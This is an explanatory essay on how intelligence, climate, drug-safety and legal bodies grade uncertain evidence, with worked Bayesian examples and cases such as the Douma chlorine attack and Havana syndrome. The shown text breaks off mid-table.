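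In one task, the captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps. They had two reports, each naming a different camp. One report had the better letter and the other had the better number, such as A3 against C1. Across 100 such pairs, the captains followed the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

In another task, participants estimated the probability that a reported attack would happen, given each combination of grades. The table shows their average answers as percentages.

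| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| **2** | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| **3** | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| **4** | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| **5** | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

A number rating one step worse lowered the captains' estimate of the chance that a report was true by about 15 percentage points, and a letter rating one step worse lowered it by about 7. They gave an E1 report a 75% chance of being true and an A5 report only 38%. This makes sense under the official definitions, because a 1 means somebody else has confirmed the claim, so it matters much less that the original source is a known liar.

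The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between any two captains, but they disagreed about the probabilities. When they saw only half of a grade, their figures for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. Sherman Kent had found the same kind of disagreement about "serious possibility" more than twenty years earlier.

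Individual captains were fairly consistent when they answered the same question twice, but less so when the question changed. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) describes Samet's comparison of the captains' choices between camps with the probabilities they assigned. A captain who chose the camp with the A3 report over the one with the C1 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, the captains gave both grades the same probability, which Samet counted as ambiguous, or put them in the opposite order. Most captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

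Samet's data also show how easily readers mistake F for a bad grade. The captains were given only the letter from a report and had to estimate what the number had been. Ten captains treated the two as unrelated, as the Army's manual said they should, and considered all six numbers equally likely. The other 27 expected letter and number to match. They thought an F source's report was more than twice as likely to have been marked "improbable" as "confirmed" (21% against 9%), and they expected "confirmed" about as rarely from an F source as from an E source. So most of these officers trusted a new source about as little as a discredited one.

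### What happens when the grades conflict

A report marked A1 or E5 is easy to interpret because its source and information ratings agree, but in A5 and E1 they conflict. In *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) tested whether such conflicts make judgements less consistent. In two small experiments with 57 participants in total, intelligence analysts estimated how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, then later estimated it again. Their two answers appeared to differ more for A5 and E1 than for grades whose ratings agreed.

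The scoring method may have produced this result. Two estimates near the top or bottom of a scale have little room to differ. People give A1 very high figures and E5 very low ones, so those grades can look stable even if agreement between letter and number has no effect.

Kelly and colleagues repeated the test with a different scoring rule and larger samples of 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw grades with no report attached. Everyone rated A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus either the pair A3 and C1 or the pair C5 and E3. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

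The earlier pattern did not reappear. Both groups gave their steadiest answers for grades whose two parts conflicted mildly, such as A3. The analysts' answers were least steady for grades whose parts agreed completely. When rescored with the new rule, the 2023 data also showed the steadiest answers for mildly conflicting grades.

The new rule is also biased, because it slightly penalises extreme answers, so it would be rash to conclude that agreement between the two ratings makes people less consistent. A fairer comparison uses only grades that people tend to place near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, answers for E1 were significantly less consistent than answers for C3, but answers for A5 were not. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that conflict between the ratings makes readers less consistent.

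There is better evidence about whether the letter or the number has more influence. Analysts thought E1 information more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but the difference was small, and it disappeared for milder conflicts such as A3 against C1. The public showed no significant difference for any pair. The gap among Samet's captains was much larger, at 37 percentage points. The captains were considering a concrete event, an attack on their camp, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that such context may have drawn attention to the number.

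Changing one word in the question, so that it asked how *trustworthy* the information was, changed the answers. Analysts now preferred the report with the better letter in all three pairs, and the public did so in two of the three. The word seems to have made people think of the source rather than the information. Someone who wants to know whether a report is true should therefore ask how likely it is to be accurate. Accuracy ratings also best predicted whether participants would use the information.

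### Replacing the code or keeping it

Irwin and Mandel argue that the code hides the grader's subjective judgement instead of guiding it. The criteria are vague, since "usually reliable" could describe a source that is right 60% or 95% of the time. The code also gives no rule for combining a letter with a number, so readers have to make up their own.

They would replace the fixed scales with flexible guidelines. Graders would work through a list of questions about the source and the claim, then give a numerical probability that the information is accurate. The people who collect information would discuss it with the analysts who use it, and estimates would be revised as new information came in. For the anonymous email, a grader might write "about 30%, because the claim fits past behaviour but we know nothing about the writer; phone records could change this a lot". That is far more useful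 than F3, provided the grader has good grounds for the 30%.

Samet had reached a similar conclusion in 1975 and proposed using a single figure for how likely a report is to be true and keeping a separate record of each source's performance. Of the captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it. Samet also admitted that it would be hard to get graders to produce figures accurate enough that 70% of the reports they marked 70% turned out to be true. Replacing a vague word with a number does not solve that problem, but it does make it possible to check the grader's record.

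Defenders of the code can point to its brevity. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* notes that a reader who sees "B2" learns about the source's record and the state of the evidence before reading the report. That matters to an office that receives hundreds of reports a day, but much less to one with a week to consider a single serious accusation. It also argues that separate grades keep an opinion of the source from becoming an opinion of the information. The field exercise suggests that graders often fail to keep the two apart, but having to give two grades at least prompts them to try.

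A better argument is that a single probability doesn't show what to do next. Samet's captains gave E3 and A5 reports almost the same chance of being true, 40% and 38%. With an E3 report, the obvious step is to look for a better source. With an A5 report, the analyst should find out whether the trusted source or everyone else has been fooled. A percentage with a sentence of reasons would convey the likelihood and help the analyst decide what to do next, and a grader can add both to the two-character rating.

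### When a good record misleads

Both the code and its alternatives rely on the source's record, but an overall record can mislead about a particular claim. Suppose the harbour pilot has made 100 reports. Ninety were about ship movements, which he can see from his boat, and 86 of those were right. Ten were about the neighbouring government's intentions, which he hears about in bars, and only 3 of those were right. His overall score is 89%, easily enough for a B. But if he now reports that the government ordered the cutting, the relevant record is 3 out of 10. Samet suggested rating a frequent source separately on each subject. But each rating then rests on fewer cases, and there may be hardly any on the subject that matters most.

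A motive to deceive is more dangerous, because a deceiver has reason to build a good record first. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source* warns that someone with direct access and a strong motive can tailor false information to mislead. The double agent Juan Pujol, whom Britain ran under the name Garbo in the Second World War, sent German intelligence a genuine warning of the Normandy landings, timed to arrive too late to be useful. Three days later he told the Germans that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais, a lie that the earlier warning helped to make believable.

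Icard (2023) proposed a grid that would make graders consider this possibility. Graders would classify the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. Honesty is hard to observe, but choosing a category at least forces the grader to ask what the source would gain by lying. That question would have been useful with Curveball, the informant who fooled US intelligence with invented claims about Iraqi weapons laboratories.

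Even a modest chance that a source is controlled can weaken her report considerably. Suppose the defence ministry official now reports that the cable cut was an accident. An honest source in her position would say so in 90% of accidents and 10% of sabotage cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of an accident. If her government controls her, she will say "accident" whatever happened. If there is a one-in-five chance that it does, the probability of her report is 92% if the cut was an accident and 28% if it was sabotage. The ratio falls to about 3.3. Her ten years of accurate reports do little to raise it again if a government that controlled her would have let her send them anyway.

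## How scientific panels, drug regulators and inquiries grade weak evidence

Climate scientists, drug regulators and investigators of chemical attacks routinely publish claims they cannot prove, as intelligence agencies do. Their published rules cover some of the choices that the Admiralty Code leaves to whoever grades the report.

### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2017), which came out of a July 2010 meeting, sets out two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on the degree of agreement. Likelihood is stated separately, as a probability, where statistics or expert judgement can support one.

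Suppose the only document in the cable case is the ship's log, and every analyst reads it as a sign of sabotage. An IPCC author would call this limited evidence with high agreement. A reader learns more from that than from "moderate confidence", because it shows that the analysts agree on the basis of little evidence and that one new document could change everybody's mind. Friedman and Zeckhauser complained that a single confidence label mixes the quality of the evidence with the range of opinion. IPCC authors assess the two separately before combining them.

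The panel's likelihood terms overlap. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, so a finding at 95% is both. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55% to 80%, so someone who has learned one scale will misread the other.

The panel's own authors follow its guidance unevenly. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed them and found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than other experts and followed it more often. When a likelihood term came with "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence", the experts gave a wider range of probabilities, whereas the people Irwin and Mandel studied mostly shifted the range rather than widening it.

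### How readers interpret the panel's phrases

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public understands these terms. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the team showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, one of four groups saw only the sentences, another could look up the official scale at any time, and the other two saw a numerical range beside each term.

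Readers took the terms to be less extreme than the panel intended, and even those who had the scale in front of them didn't follow it consistently. The team repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and found much the same result everywhere. One sentence said heatwaves were "very likely" to become more frequent. Fordham University reported that only a small minority of readers put the probability above 90%, while the vast majority put it at around 70%. The panel meant at least 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, about a quarter of that minimum.

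Readers take every probability term to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended, so when an agency calls an alleged crime "very unlikely", many readers will think it more probable than the agency does.

Printing the range beside the word helped considerably. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of readers whose figures fell within the official range. Even then, only 40% of people gave matching figures, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the science news site SciDev.Net. Budescu suspected that some participants had factored in their own opinion of the climate claims, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for it. In another of the team's experiments, people's interpretations varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. A reader who answers 70% may have understood the word but been less confident in the panel's judgement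 than the panel was. Adjusting the figure for that doubt can be sensible when deciding what to believe, but it gives the wrong answer when the question is what the author meant.

Being able to look up the scale was not enough for the volunteers, and a table of terms at the back of an intelligence assessment gives readers the same kind of help, so the numbers belong in the sentence itself. Budescu (2016) also recommended that IPCC authors be free to narrow the range when their data allow it. For example, if "likely" stood for 60–85% by default, an author could write "likely (65–75%)".

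### Grading one report about a drug

Drug regulators have to work with weaker evidence. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, usually without proof that the drug caused them. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's international collection of these reports, developed a widely used system for grading individual cases. The table paraphrases its criteria.

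| Category | What the assessor needs to see |
|---|---|
| certain | plausible timing; no other disease or drug that could explain the event; a plausible response when the patient stops the drug; an event distinctive enough to point to the drug; if necessary, a recurrence when the patient takes it again |
| probable | reasonable timing; other explanations unlikely; a reasonable response to stopping |
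| possible | reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could explain the event |
| unlikely | timing that makes a link improbable, and a plausible alternative explanation |
| conditional (unclassified) | too little information so far, with more to come |
| unassessable (unclassifiable) | insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can supplement or check |

The last two categories distinguish missing information that somebody can still supply from information that will stay missing. The Admiralty Code does not make this distinction, so an analyst who receives an F6 report cannot tell from the grade whether it is worth waiting for more information.

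Few cases are "certain" or "unlikely". WHO-UMC (2018) explains that adverse reactions are rarely specific to one drug, that diagnostic tests usually don't exist, and that doctors can rarely justify giving a patient the suspected drug again. It adds that no such grading system has been shown to estimate probability precisely and reliably. "Probable" therefore describes the features of a case and does not correspond to a percentage range. Some assessors prefer Naranjo's 1981 algorithm, which converts the answers to ten questions into a score. By 2008 reviewers had counted 34 methods, and specialists still had not agreed on the best one.

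A single report of harm from a drug proves little, because people often fall ill by coincidence while taking a medicine. Suppose a million people start taking a new pill, and each month 1 in 100,000 people their age develops a serious liver injury for unrelated reasons. About ten of the new users will develop one in their first month even if the pill is harmless. Each of their doctors will see a patient who took a new drug and then got sick, and may rightly report it.

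### Finding a signal in many reports

Regulators can learn more by comparing a drug's reports with those for other drugs. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

**proportional reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the event ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it**

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about the new pill, and 30 of them (3%) mention liver injury. It also holds 200,000 reports about other drugs, and 1,000 of those (0.5%) mention liver injury. The ratio is 3 ÷ 0.5, or 6. At the other drugs' rate, only about 5 of the pill's reports would have mentioned liver injury.

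One common rule flags a drug and an event for review when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance alone. Here it is about 117, so the pill easily qualifies. The result is a signal, a possible causal link that deserves investigation.

A ratio of 6 does not mean that the pill makes liver injury six times as common, because the database does not show how many people took the pill or how many injuries went unreported. The ratio can also change when the risk of liver injury does not. If 2,000 patients report nausea, liver injury falls to 1% of the pill's reports and the ratio drops to 2. If a newspaper story instead prompts doctors to report 30 old liver cases, the ratio rises to nearly 12.

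Comparing reports about one drug with reports about others makes poor reports useful, because some of their faults cancel out. Doctors who are too quick to blame one drug will do the same with others, which raises both of the shares being compared. Publicity about one drug does not cancel out, because it affects only that drug's reports. A similar comparison could have helped in judging the 200 or so reports of missiles in Cuba before 1962. If refugees from countries without missiles had reported them just as often, the Cuban reports would have been weak evidence.

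Vaccine-safety assessors ask separately whether a vaccine can cause an illness and whether it did so in a particular patient. A safety signal bears mainly on the first question. Similarly, good evidence that a government has cut other cables makes it more likely that it cut a particular cable, but somebody still has to investigate that case.

### Standards of proof

Inquiries into a single event use thresholds instead. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a low threshold, suited to opening a case or arresting a suspect. The balance of probabilities, the usual standard in English civil courts, is met when a claim is more likely true than false. US courts apply a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, to some serious civil claims such as fraud. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the balance of probabilities corresponds to an obvious number (above 50%),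 and judges generally avoid giving percentages for the two higher standards.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, set up its Investigation and Identification Team to determine who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. In the team's first report, the OPCW (2020) defined "reasonable grounds" as a sufficient and reliable body of information that would allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved. It considered this standard close to "reasonable suspicion" and cited the International Criminal Court, which issues arrest warrants on "reasonable grounds to believe".

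"Reasonable grounds" does not necessarily mean more than 50%. In 2010, ruling on a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, the International Criminal Court's appeals judges held that guilt did not have to be the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence at that stage. The phrase means only that the evidence has passed a minimum, whereas "more than likely", the term another OPCW mission used for its finding that attackers had used sarin in the town of Ltamenah, expresses a probability (OPCW, 2017).

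### The attribution of the Douma attack

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the rebel-held city of Douma, dozens of people died in an apartment building. The OPCW (2023) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on residential buildings. It said the helicopter was under the control of a Syrian military unit called the Tiger Forces. Gas from one cylinder killed 43 people whom its investigators could name.

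The team had to establish that the cylinders released chlorine, that they fell from the air, and that a Syrian crew dropped them. The chemical evidence was strong. Samples from the first building contained highly chlorinated compounds close to the cylinder and less chlorinated ones down on the street, as expected if gas had spread from the roof. Anyone faking this with bleach would have had to produce a convincing pattern at two sites without knowing where inspectors would take samples.

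Experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories to test whether the cylinders fell from the air. The damage at the first building implied a drop of at least 175 metres, and no adjacent building was taller. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between about 19:10 and 19:40. Flight observers recorded five Mi-8/17 helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23 and at least five over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. The flight from Dumayr to Douma takes about 8 to 15 minutes.

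The evidence about who flew the helicopter was weaker. Syria and Russia both used Mi-8/17s in the offensive. The team had no conclusive information that anyone but Syria operated the ones over Douma that evening, and it had previously found that Syrian crews dropped similar cylinders elsewhere. Its link to the Tiger Forces relied partly on unnamed sources that it called credible. The team applied "reasonable grounds" to its whole conclusion, so the phrase does not show that the evidence for a helicopter was stronger than the evidence for a particular unit. The team could not tell whether one helicopter or two had carried the cylinders, and it could not link an alleged radio transcript to the attack, partly because the times did not match.

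Syria rejected all of this. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Atieh (2023), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh*, called the team illegitimate on the grounds that the treaty gave it no legal basis, and complained separately that only 82 of the 193 member states had supported the decision behind it. Both complaints concern the team's authority and are not evidence about what happened in Douma. Atieh also asked whether any system of justice uses a phrase like "reasonable grounds to believe". The International Criminal Court uses it, but not as the standard for conviction.

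Atieh's physical objections deserve more attention. At the second building, the cylinder supposedly broke through a concrete roof and came to rest on a bed not directly under the hole. The OPCW's ballistics expert thought it might have hit the floor slowly, turned and bounced. The team called this possible in one paragraph of its findings but stated the bounce as fact in another. A bed is an odd place for a cylinder to land, but any exact resting place would be improbable, so the objection depends on how well the rival explanation, staging, accounts for the whole scene. People staging the attack would have had to carry assemblies weighing nearly 300 kg up several flights of stairs in two buildings, unnoticed and under heavy shelling. Atieh also pointed to traces of explosive in the concrete as proof that the crater at the first building was older. In a heavily shelled city, such traces would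 be unsurprising whether or not the crater was older, so their likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

Atieh had a stronger case about the cause of death. An earlier OPCW mission had been unable to link the deaths to a specific chemical. The team inferred chlorine from symptoms, witness accounts, a toxicologist's opinion and two models of how the gas spread. This evidence is consistent but indirect.

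Russia, Syria's ally, had already attacked the wording of the team's first report, on Ltamenah. Russia's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents of the Alleged Use* (2020) argued that the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" showed the team could not reach an unequivocal conclusion. It also objected to remote investigation, anonymous sources and samples that opposition-linked rescuers had handed over months later. In February 2023 Russia's UN ambassador refused to recognise the Douma report either and complained that it used open-source information without data from the site, according to TASS's *OPCW’s findings on Syria’s Douma incident beyond any criticism*.

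The complaint about missing site data is weaker for Douma, where OPCW inspectors collected samples themselves about two weeks after the attack. Syria refused to let the later team visit, and neither government supplied the official flight data the team wanted. The objection to anonymous sources is fair, because the public cannot check whether "various sources" are independent of one another.

The wording states only the minimum standard that the evidence met, so Russia is wrong to treat it as a measure of how strong the evidence was. The Douma team wrote that it could find no other plausible explanation for the evidence, which is more than its standard required. The OPCW (2026) used the same wording for its standard when it attributed a 2016 chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita to a helicopter under the Tiger Forces' control, although it had better evidence by then. Bashar al-Assad's government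 had fallen, and the new authorities had given the team original documents and its first full access to the country.

Syria had also claimed that the team existed to blame its government. The OPCW (2024) attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack in Marea to the Islamic State group. This is only weak evidence against that claim, because the Western governments that Syria accused of steering the team were also fighting the Islamic State.

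Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, reported for Syria's state news agency that the new government had given the OPCW about 100,000 files. These could show whether the team was right about Douma, although Assad's opponents chose which files to hand over.

### What intelligence agencies do not publish

The criteria for calling a suspected drug reaction "probable" are public, so anyone can use them to challenge an assessor's rating. US intelligence agencies publish their likelihood scale, but they have no common public test for moving a judgement from low to moderate confidence.

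Drug regulators also keep databases of past reports, which they can compare with new ones. Intelligence agencies keep records on their sources, but the public cannot look up how many "likely" judgements proved correct or how often analysts reversed low-confidence ones. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for deciding how far to trust a new judgement.

The OPCW team stated its standard of proof before it named anyone. An agency that writes "we assess that the neighbouring government ordered the cutting" does not say how strong the evidence had to be for it to publish that. The agency has good reason to keep the name of a source in the port secret, but much less reason to withhold its criteria, overall record or standard of proof, which it could publish without identifying anybody.

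## How far a hedged report should change a belief

In the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. A reader can judge any unlikely claim the same way, by asking which is less probable, the event or a false report of it.

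In modern terms, a report should leave a reader thinking that a claim is more likely true than false only if

**prior × probability of the report if the claim is true > (1 − prior) × probability of the report if the claim is false**

By Hume's standard, a report justifies believing a claim only if its likelihood ratio is larger than the prior odds against the claim. In the cable example, the odds against sabotage were 99 to 1 and the port source's report had a ratio of 12, so Hume would not have believed there was sabotage. But the report still raised the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 11%. Hume's standard can be used to decide whether to believe a claim, but not how much a report should change its probability.

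Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's work after Bayes died, argued in 1767 that people rightly believe reports of very improbable things, such as which ticket won a lottery. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets and a newspaper prints the wrong number 1% of the time. The prior odds against ticket 79 are 9,999 to 1, but if the newspaper reports that it won, a reader should be 99% sure that it did. A mistaken newspaper could have printed any of 9,999 wrong numbers, so the report is about 990,000 times as likely if ticket 79 won as if it lost. This figure is the likelihood ratio.

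An accusation of sabotage is rarely strong evidence on its own, because a mistaken or malicious source would make the same accusation. Details help only if such a source would have been unlikely to come up with them. If an anonymous email gives the time of a phone call and the phone company's records later match, that is strong evidence that the writer knew something. Vivid details that nobody can check add little, since a liar can invent them.

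### "It is unverified, so it should change nothing"

People often dismiss hedged reports with this argument:

1. Nobody has verified the report.
2. A report that nobody has verified is not evidence.
3. Therefore it should not change anyone's belief.

The second premise is false. A report should leave belief unchanged only if it was equally likely to appear whether or not the claim is true, and being unverified does not make it so. The port source's reports have a ratio of 12 before anyone checks them. The premise would also make verification impossible. If the coastguard's radar reading matches the harbour pilot's story, that reading is itself an unverified report, so under the premise it could not confirm the story.

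A newspaper may still be right not to print an unverified claim as fact, but that is a decision about its standard of proof. A failed attempt to verify the claim may count against it, so a reader needs to know whether "unverified" means nobody has looked or somebody looked and found nothing.

### "They would not say it without reason"

The opposite mistake is just as common:

1. A serious agency published the claim.
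2. It would not have done so without a reason.
3. Therefore the claim is probably true.

Here the second premise is usually true, but the conclusion does not follow. An agency may publish for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true, such as a legal duty or fear of blame for missing a threat. Even if it publishes because it has real evidence, that evidence may be too weak to make the claim probable, as with the port source, most of whose sabotage reports are false.

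The agency may also have based its probability mostly on its own starting assumption, in which case a reader who adopts the probability without adjusting it also adopts the assumption.

### Removing the agency's prior

Suppose an agency puts the probability that the neighbouring government ordered the cable cut at 60%, and a reader had put it at 10%. The 60% is not a likelihood ratio. It is the agency's posterior, which combines its evidence with its prior. To use the evidence without the prior, the reader has to work backwards. The agency's final odds equal its starting odds multiplied by the ratio of its evidence, so

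**implied ratio = agency's final odds ÷ agency's starting odds**

If the agency started at 30%, its odds rose from 30:70 (0.43) to 60:40 (1.5), which implies a ratio of 3.5. Multiplying the reader's starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3.5 gives 3.5 to 9, or 28%.

The result depends heavily on where the agency started:

| Agency's prior | Implied ratio of its evidence | A reader's 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
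| 10% | 13.5 | 60% |
| 20% | 6 | 40% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 60% | 1 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 5% |

In the last row, an agency's "probably" is a reason to *doubt* the claim, because the agency was more confident before it saw its evidence.

Agencies rarely publish their priors. The best substitute is an earlier assessment of the same question. If there isn't one, the reader has to guess the prior from how often such things happen. The reader should also ask why the agency's prior differs from their own. If the agency started at 30% because it knows how often the neighbour uses merchant ships for sabotage, the reader should move towards that figure. If it started that high because its staff spend their days thinking about sabotage, the reader should remove the prior's effect from the agency's estimate.

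Priors can account for large disagreements between people who have read the same files. In spring 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the CIA team leader put the chance as high as 95%, while Michael Morell said 60%. Everyone was looking at the same intelligence, so Morell thought the differences came from past experience. He had been through the mistake over Iraq's weapons. If both agreed that the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 6, the team leader must have started at 76% and Morell at 20%.

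The implied ratio also helps when two analysts have seen different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and goes to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes to 40%. Each would go higher after seeing the other's evidence, so the combined estimate should be above 40%, not between the two. The implied ratios are about 8 and 13. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the probability from 5% to 84%.

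### Discounting and low confidence

A reader who doesn't fully trust the agency's reading of its evidence can discount it by raising the implied ratio to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the evidence full weight and 0 gives it none. Taking the square root (a power of one half) reduces a ratio of 3.5 to about 1.9, which raises the reader's belief from 10% to 17% instead of 28%.

Taking the square root is a rule of thumb, and there is no proof that one half is the right power. A more careful reader would estimate the ratio by describing how the analysis might have gone wrong. Suppose that a sound analysis would produce this judgement in 70% of cases where the claim is true and 20% where it is false, which gives the ratio of 3.5. A worthless analysis would produce it 45% of the time either way. If the reader thinks the analysis is equally likely to be sound or worthless, the probabilities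 average 57.5% when the claim is true and 32.5% when it is false. The ratio is then about 1.8, close to the square root of 3.5.

The two methods diverge when the evidence looks very strong. If the figures for a sound analysis were 90% and 0.9%, the ratio would be 100 and its square root 10. But an even chance that the analysis is worthless would reduce the ratio to about 3. Taking the square root therefore gives the evidence too much weight when the reader's worry is that somebody made the whole thing up.

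If an agency reports a 60% probability with low confidence and its analysts did their job, the 60% already allows for the weak evidence. With better evidence, they might have said 90% or 10%. The "low confidence" label then means only that the estimate may change later, and a reader who discounts the 60% further because of it counts the same weakness twice.

But a "low confidence" label can also help a reader guess the agency's prior. Thin evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so an agency that has little evidence and still says 60% probably started near 60%. A reader who had assumed a prior of 30% should raise that guess, which lowers the implied ratio, so the reader's own belief should move less. It should also move less if the analysts seem to have taken a doubtful source at face value and added "low confidence" to acknowledge the doubt.

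### How overconfident officials are

High-confidence judgements may need discounting too. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials at four military colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

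Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also scored their accuracy by the squared error of their probabilities, where lower is better, and the average score was 0.280. Answering "50%" to every question would have scored 0.250, better than 68% of the officials. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated higher were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

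Expressing probabilities in words instead of numbers did not help. Statements officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, while statements they gave a "remote chance" were true only 12% of the time. This difference fits a second bias Friedman found, a tendency to accept whatever claim is put forward. In one experiment, half the officials estimated the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half estimated the reverse. The two average estimates should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%.

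This second bias matters for accusations, because an official judging whether a government cut a cable is assessing a claim somebody has already made. If one group of officials puts the chance of sabotage at 60%, another might put the chance of an accident at 50%. Scaling both down so that they add up to 100% leaves sabotage at about 55%.

Friedman acknowledges the study's obvious weakness, which is that the officials were giving quick answers to a survey, whereas a published assessment goes through weeks of drafting and argument. The 57% also depends on how many of the statements were true, so a reader can't replace every official 90% with 57%. The evidence from real intelligence work is mixed. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them *under*confident.

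Still, correcting for overconfidence can make a large difference. An agency that moves from 30% to 90% implies a likelihood ratio of 21, which takes a reader from 10% to 70%. If the agency should have said 57% instead of 90%, the ratio is about 3 and the reader ends at 26%. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, randomly chosen officials spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence. They had an average score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. So an agency's estimates need less discounting if it trains its analysts this way and scores their accuracy.

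### Whether to keep a range

Guesses about priors and discounts produce a range of answers, and a reader has to decide whether to keep the range or reduce it to a single figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue against keeping it. If every figure from 40% to 80% is equally plausible, they say, anyone deciding what to do now should act exactly as if the figure were 60%. They think the range of estimates President Obama heard about Abbottabad only confused matters. Estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%, but he concluded that the odds were about even. The lowest estimate came from a team told to be sceptical, so it arguably deserved less weight than the others.

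Their argument is sound for someone who must decide today and can learn nothing more, but a reader of a published assessment is in a different position. If the agency's prior could have been anywhere from 20% to 50%, the reader's 10% could become anything from 40% to 14%. Writing down only "28%" would hide that most of this spread comes from not knowing the agency's prior. A reader who keeps the range knows to look for that prior, and can still use a middle figure if they have to decide before finding it. Some philosophers go further and hold that weak evidence may not justify any single probability.

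### Which reports reach the reader

The likelihood ratio should account for every step by which the report reached the reader, including why it was passed on. Suppose ten offices study the cable cut independently, and each is as reliable as the port source, reporting "sabotage" in 60% of sabotage cases and 5% of accidents. An official who wants a tougher policy leaks one memo that reports "sabotage".

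If the cut was sabotage, the official was almost sure to find such a memo. If it was an accident, the chance that at least one of the ten offices got it wrong is still 40%. The leaked memo's ratio is therefore about 2.5 instead of 12, and the memo raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to only 2.5%. If the reader could see that the other nine memos all said "accident", the ten together would count against sabotage by about 200 to 1.

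Selection weakens a report when someone chose it from among many, so a reader should ask how many others the leaker or publisher could have used. If only one office studied the cut, its report keeps the full ratio of 12 even if its policy is to publish only findings of sabotage, because there were no other reports to choose from.

Under a policy like that, silence is also evidence. If the office studied the cut and published nothing, the ratio is 40% to 95%, or 0.42, which mildly favours an accident. A failure to find evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that the search would have succeeded if the claim were true. Suppose a reader puts the probability of sabotage at 20%, and investigators then find no proof of it. If they had an 80% chance of finding proof had there been sabotage, the probability falls to about 5%. If they had only a 20% chance, it falls to 17%.

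Someone who believes a report of a covert act can always say that the culprits were too skilled to leave traces. This makes the lack of traces weaker evidence against the report, but the believer must then claim that there was both a culprit and an undetectable method, which is less probable than a culprit alone.

### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, US diplomats in Havana began reporting symptoms such as vertigo and extreme headaches, and officials later reported hundreds of similar incidents around the world. The US government calls them anomalous health incidents. Many of those affected believe Russia attacked them with a weapon that emits pulses of radio energy.

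Seven agencies gave judgements in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023). The agencies updated those judgements in January 2025 in the council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025).

| Agencies | March 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| five | very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible (two at moderate-to-high confidence, three at moderate) | the same |
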